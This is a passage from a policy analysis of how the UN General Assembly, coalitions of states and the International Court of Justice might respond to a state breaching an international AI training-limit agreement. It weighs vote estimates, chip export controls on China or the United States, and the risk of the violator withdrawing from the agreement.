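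There is less evidence for China. The Assembly is not known to have condemned the People's Republic since it took China's seat in 1971. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council rejected even a debate on a UN report about abuses in Xinjiang, by 19 votes to 17 with 11 abstentions. Many developing countries also depend on Chinese trade and loans. But an inspection agency's finding that China had broken a treaty might persuade governments that see human rights as an internal matter.

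An export limit would attract fewer votes than a finding. In 2022, 141 states voted to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but only 93 voted to suspend it from the Human Rights Council. Support fell by about a third, and votes against rose from 5 to 24. Applying the same changes to the optimistic China case gives about 74 votes to 41, eight yes votes short of two-thirds. The optimistic American case gives about 92 to 27 and passes easily, while the pessimistic American case gives 53 to 46 and fails.

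Sponsors should therefore put the four measures in separate drafts. A request for a court opinion has the best chance, because it needs only a simple majority. If states voted on it as they did on the finding, it would pass in all four cases, even the one against China, where the vote would be 65 to 50.

### A common finding

Governments can accuse another state of breaking a treaty without going through the Assembly, and a group of them could publish a joint statement the same day they read the agency's report. An Assembly resolution would mainly give them common terms. It could name the data centre, state the limit and describe what would end the breach, such as stopping the run and letting inspectors seal the chips. Without an agreed text, one government might demand that China halt the run while another demanded that it destroy the model, and China could exploit the difference.

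The finding would also give governments political cover. If China were the violator, Brazil or Indonesia might not want to repeat an American accusation, especially after the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. They could more easily endorse an independent agency's report alongside a hundred other states. If the United States were the violator, Germany or Japan could support a finding about the facts without joining any sanctions. In legal disputes over later sanctions, a finding could serve as evidence, but it could not excuse sanctions that broke a treaty.

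### An evidence body

As long as the agency could still inspect and publish its findings, a new evidence body would mostly duplicate its work. The new body would become useful if the violator expelled the inspectors or persuaded the agreement's governing council to keep their findings secret.

The body could interview engineers who had left the country and compare satellite images, electricity use and chip sales. Scher and colleagues list several of these kinds of evidence as ways for intelligence agencies to locate chips. Willing states would already hold much of this evidence, but other governments might not trust a file prepared in Washington or Beijing. Those states could give their evidence to a UN body to create a public record without asking everyone to trust the original source.

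An AI evidence body could not realistically influence a 96-day training run, given that the investigation mechanism for Syria had no head until about seven months after the Assembly created it. The AI body would be more useful for later claims, or for deciding whether to readmit the violator to normal cooperation. It would also have to keep some findings secret, because a detailed account of how the violator trained a dangerous model could help others copy it.

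### Who controls the chips

The Assembly could ask every state to stop supplying the violator with advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, but only a few suppliers could make much difference. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the specialised memory those chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. Other essential equipment comes mainly from Japan and the United States.

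| Supplier | Main contribution | If China were the violator | If the United States were the violator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Chip design, equipment | Would probably tighten existing limits | Would not restrict itself |
| Taiwan | Chip manufacturing | Would probably tighten its limits | Very unlikely to comply |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Would probably tighten its limits | Unlikely to comply |
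| Japan | Equipment, chemicals | Would probably tighten its limits | Unlikely to comply |
| South Korea | Memory chips | Would probably comply in part | Unlikely to comply |

Taiwan is not a UN member, and UN bodies treat it as part of China, so an Assembly resolution could not name it as a state. Sponsors could address the request to "all suppliers", or use the neutral term "customs territory", under which Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization. Taiwan would then decide whether to comply. It could not vote on the resolution, although the request would depend on it more than on almost any UN member.

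### A chip limit on China

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The rule of 19 November 2026 extended these restrictions to remote use. Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that gives China-based companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because someone might pass them on.

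An Assembly recommendation would do little to change policy in the main supplying countries. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to send its most advanced machines to China, and Japan also restricts exports of chip-making equipment. Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in 2025. South Korea would find it harder to tighten its limits because Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China.

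The larger problem is enforcement. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total reached China. That is over three times the power of the cluster in the constructed case, so China could probably finish the forbidden run with chips already in the country.

Better enforcement could still matter for later runs. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It estimates that strictly enforcing the rules and ending American licences for Nvidia's H200 chip would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the advantage could be between 5 and 17 times, depending mainly on how many chips China can make.

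China would respond by trying to replace foreign chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese analysts expect tighter controls to restrict access to advanced computing somewhat but also speed up the switch to domestic chips. The newspaper has an interest in making sanctions look futile, but Rhodium Group's wide range for 2030 reflects the same uncertainty.

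The Assembly would probably help most in transit countries. Malaysia and Indonesia may not want to appear to be enforcing American law against their largest trading partner. A UN recommendation would let them inspect shipments and question buyers in support of a treaty instead. This benefit might be small, as Singapore's record on arms for Myanmar suggests.

The Assembly could also recommend that all suppliers apply the same threshold to remote use, which would make it harder for a buyer to shop around for the weakest rule. The American rule applies above a computing capacity equal to about 760 H100 chips. A data centre with that many could exceed the AI agreement's training limit in about 38 days, so a state could enforce the American rule properly and still allow a breach. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring any group of more than 16 such chips.

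### A chip limit on the United States

If the United States were the violator, the Assembly would find it easier to pass a chip limit but much harder to make it work. The most important supplier outside the United States is Taiwan, which relies on American weapons and political support to deter an attack by China. Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, and the Netherlands is in NATO. All four would be reluctant to cut off its supply because it protects them.

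The suppliers also depend on American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that under the new rule, American controls still apply worldwide to certain foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. If TSMC stopped supplying American customers, the United States could threaten its access to equipment and software. Even before any retaliation, TSMC would lose well over half of its revenue, which comes from those customers.

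A limit would also not affect the 300,000 chips already in use, and TSMC and others make some advanced chips in the United States. China could restrict rare earth exports, as it did on a large scale in 2025, but that would be Chinese economic pressure rather than a chip limit, and China would not need an Assembly vote to do it.

Other governments would have better options than a chip embargo. They could refuse to host data centres for the company doing the training, or keep the finished model off their markets. These steps would reduce the company's income without requiring Taiwan to give up its main customers. The Assembly could recommend them in the same resolution, so that governments that wanted to act would have a common list of measures.

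### A question for the Court

Only the Assembly or another authorised UN body can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, so this is the one measure of the four that a coalition of willing states could not take on its own. If the AI agreement let parties sue one another at the Court, they could seek a binding judgment instead, but China and the United States would probably refuse such a clause.

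A useful question to the Court would be mostly legal. The Assembly could ask whether the agreement bans a run that passes the limit in several stages, or whether other parties may respond by suspending their own duties. The Court would be poorly placed to determine how many operations a secret data centre had performed, since it would have to rely on the agency's report.

The Court's opinion would come months after the run had finished. It could still affect later behaviour, because every party would know what the agreement meant and the violator could not rely on the same excuse again. The violator would probably reject an opinion against it, as Israel did in 2025, but companies in other countries might hesitate to sell to a project the Court had called unlawful.

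### If the vote is weak or the violator leaves

A weak vote could help the violator. With 65 votes for, 50 against and 68 abstentions, the finding against China would fail, and Beijing could say that most of the world had refused to condemn it. The vote wouldn't weaken the agency's evidence, but many people would remember it instead of the agency's report.

Sponsors can reduce this risk by counting support in advance and withdrawing a draft that would fail. In the China version, they should probably ask for a vote only on the court opinion unless at least a hundred states support the finding. Withdrawing a draft also makes it look as if the breach has no consequences, but a joint statement by 60 governments would look better than a defeat.

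Condemnation might also push the violator out of the agreement. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, gives some support to this fear. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. But Russia had already stopped allowing inspections in August 2022, and it gave Western support for Ukraine as its main reason for the suspension. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could inspect the other to check.

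A similar exit from an AI agreement would be a serious loss if inspectors still had access to the violator's other data centres. The violator would remain responsible for breaches it committed as a party, but other states could no longer monitor what it did next. This is a good reason to keep the demands limited and reversible. If the text lifted the export limits once inspectors confirmed that the run had stopped, the violator would have something to gain by staying.

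The violator would probably also claim that its rival had cheated first. Rhodium Group describes an argument by Anthropic and others that the United States can risk slowing its AI development only if China does too. A government that thinks this way may leave the agreement because it distrusts the other side, whatever the Assembly says. Reliable inspections of both countries would do more to prevent that than softer language in a resolution.

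### Unequal treatment

The vote estimates suggest that the Assembly would treat the same breach differently depending on who committed it. In the pessimistic cases, it would find against the United States but not against China. Americans could reasonably complain that this was politics and not law. China could also complain if the Assembly passed a chip limit against it after doing nothing about the American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

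The treaty could limit this problem by requiring every report of a breach to go to the Assembly with the same draft text, with blanks only for the name of the state and the facts. States could still vote differently from case to case, but the identical wording would make a double standard easier to see.

The General Assembly's selectivity is not a strong argument for leaving enforcement to a smaller group. A coalition of American allies would be even more selective, because it would act against China and almost certainly not against the United States.

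### A coalition outside the UN

A coalition whose members agree can act much faster than the Assembly, as Western governments did when they sanctioned Russia in 2022. The November 2026 chip rule also had an effect within weeks. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule.

Coalitions are not always quick, though. The United States restricted chip-making equipment in October 2022, but Japan's matching rules took effect more than nine months later, and the Dutch rules almost eleven months later. The November 2026 rule also gives data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, which is almost as long as the run in the constructed case.

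A single member can block a larger group, just as a permanent member can block the Council. Wasil and colleagues discuss the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which countries coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology. It works by consensus, and other members accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. An AI coalition would need to exclude the violator and let the remaining members act without unanimity.

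If China were the violator, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could impose an effective chip limit without the Assembly, and they should not wait for it. An Assembly recommendation six weeks later could bring in the transit countries, whose cooperation the coalition needs but cannot easily compel. The two approaches would conflict only if early sanctions made the case look like an American project and reduced support for the resolution. The coalition could reduce that risk by publishing the agency's evidence first and tying its measures to the treaty's limit.

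If the United States were the violator, no comparable coalition would exist, because its allies are the states best placed to cut off its chips, and those most willing to condemn it supply few of the parts it needs. The Assembly would be the easiest place to gather a large majority against the breach, but that majority would have to rely on denying the United States data centres, customers and market access.
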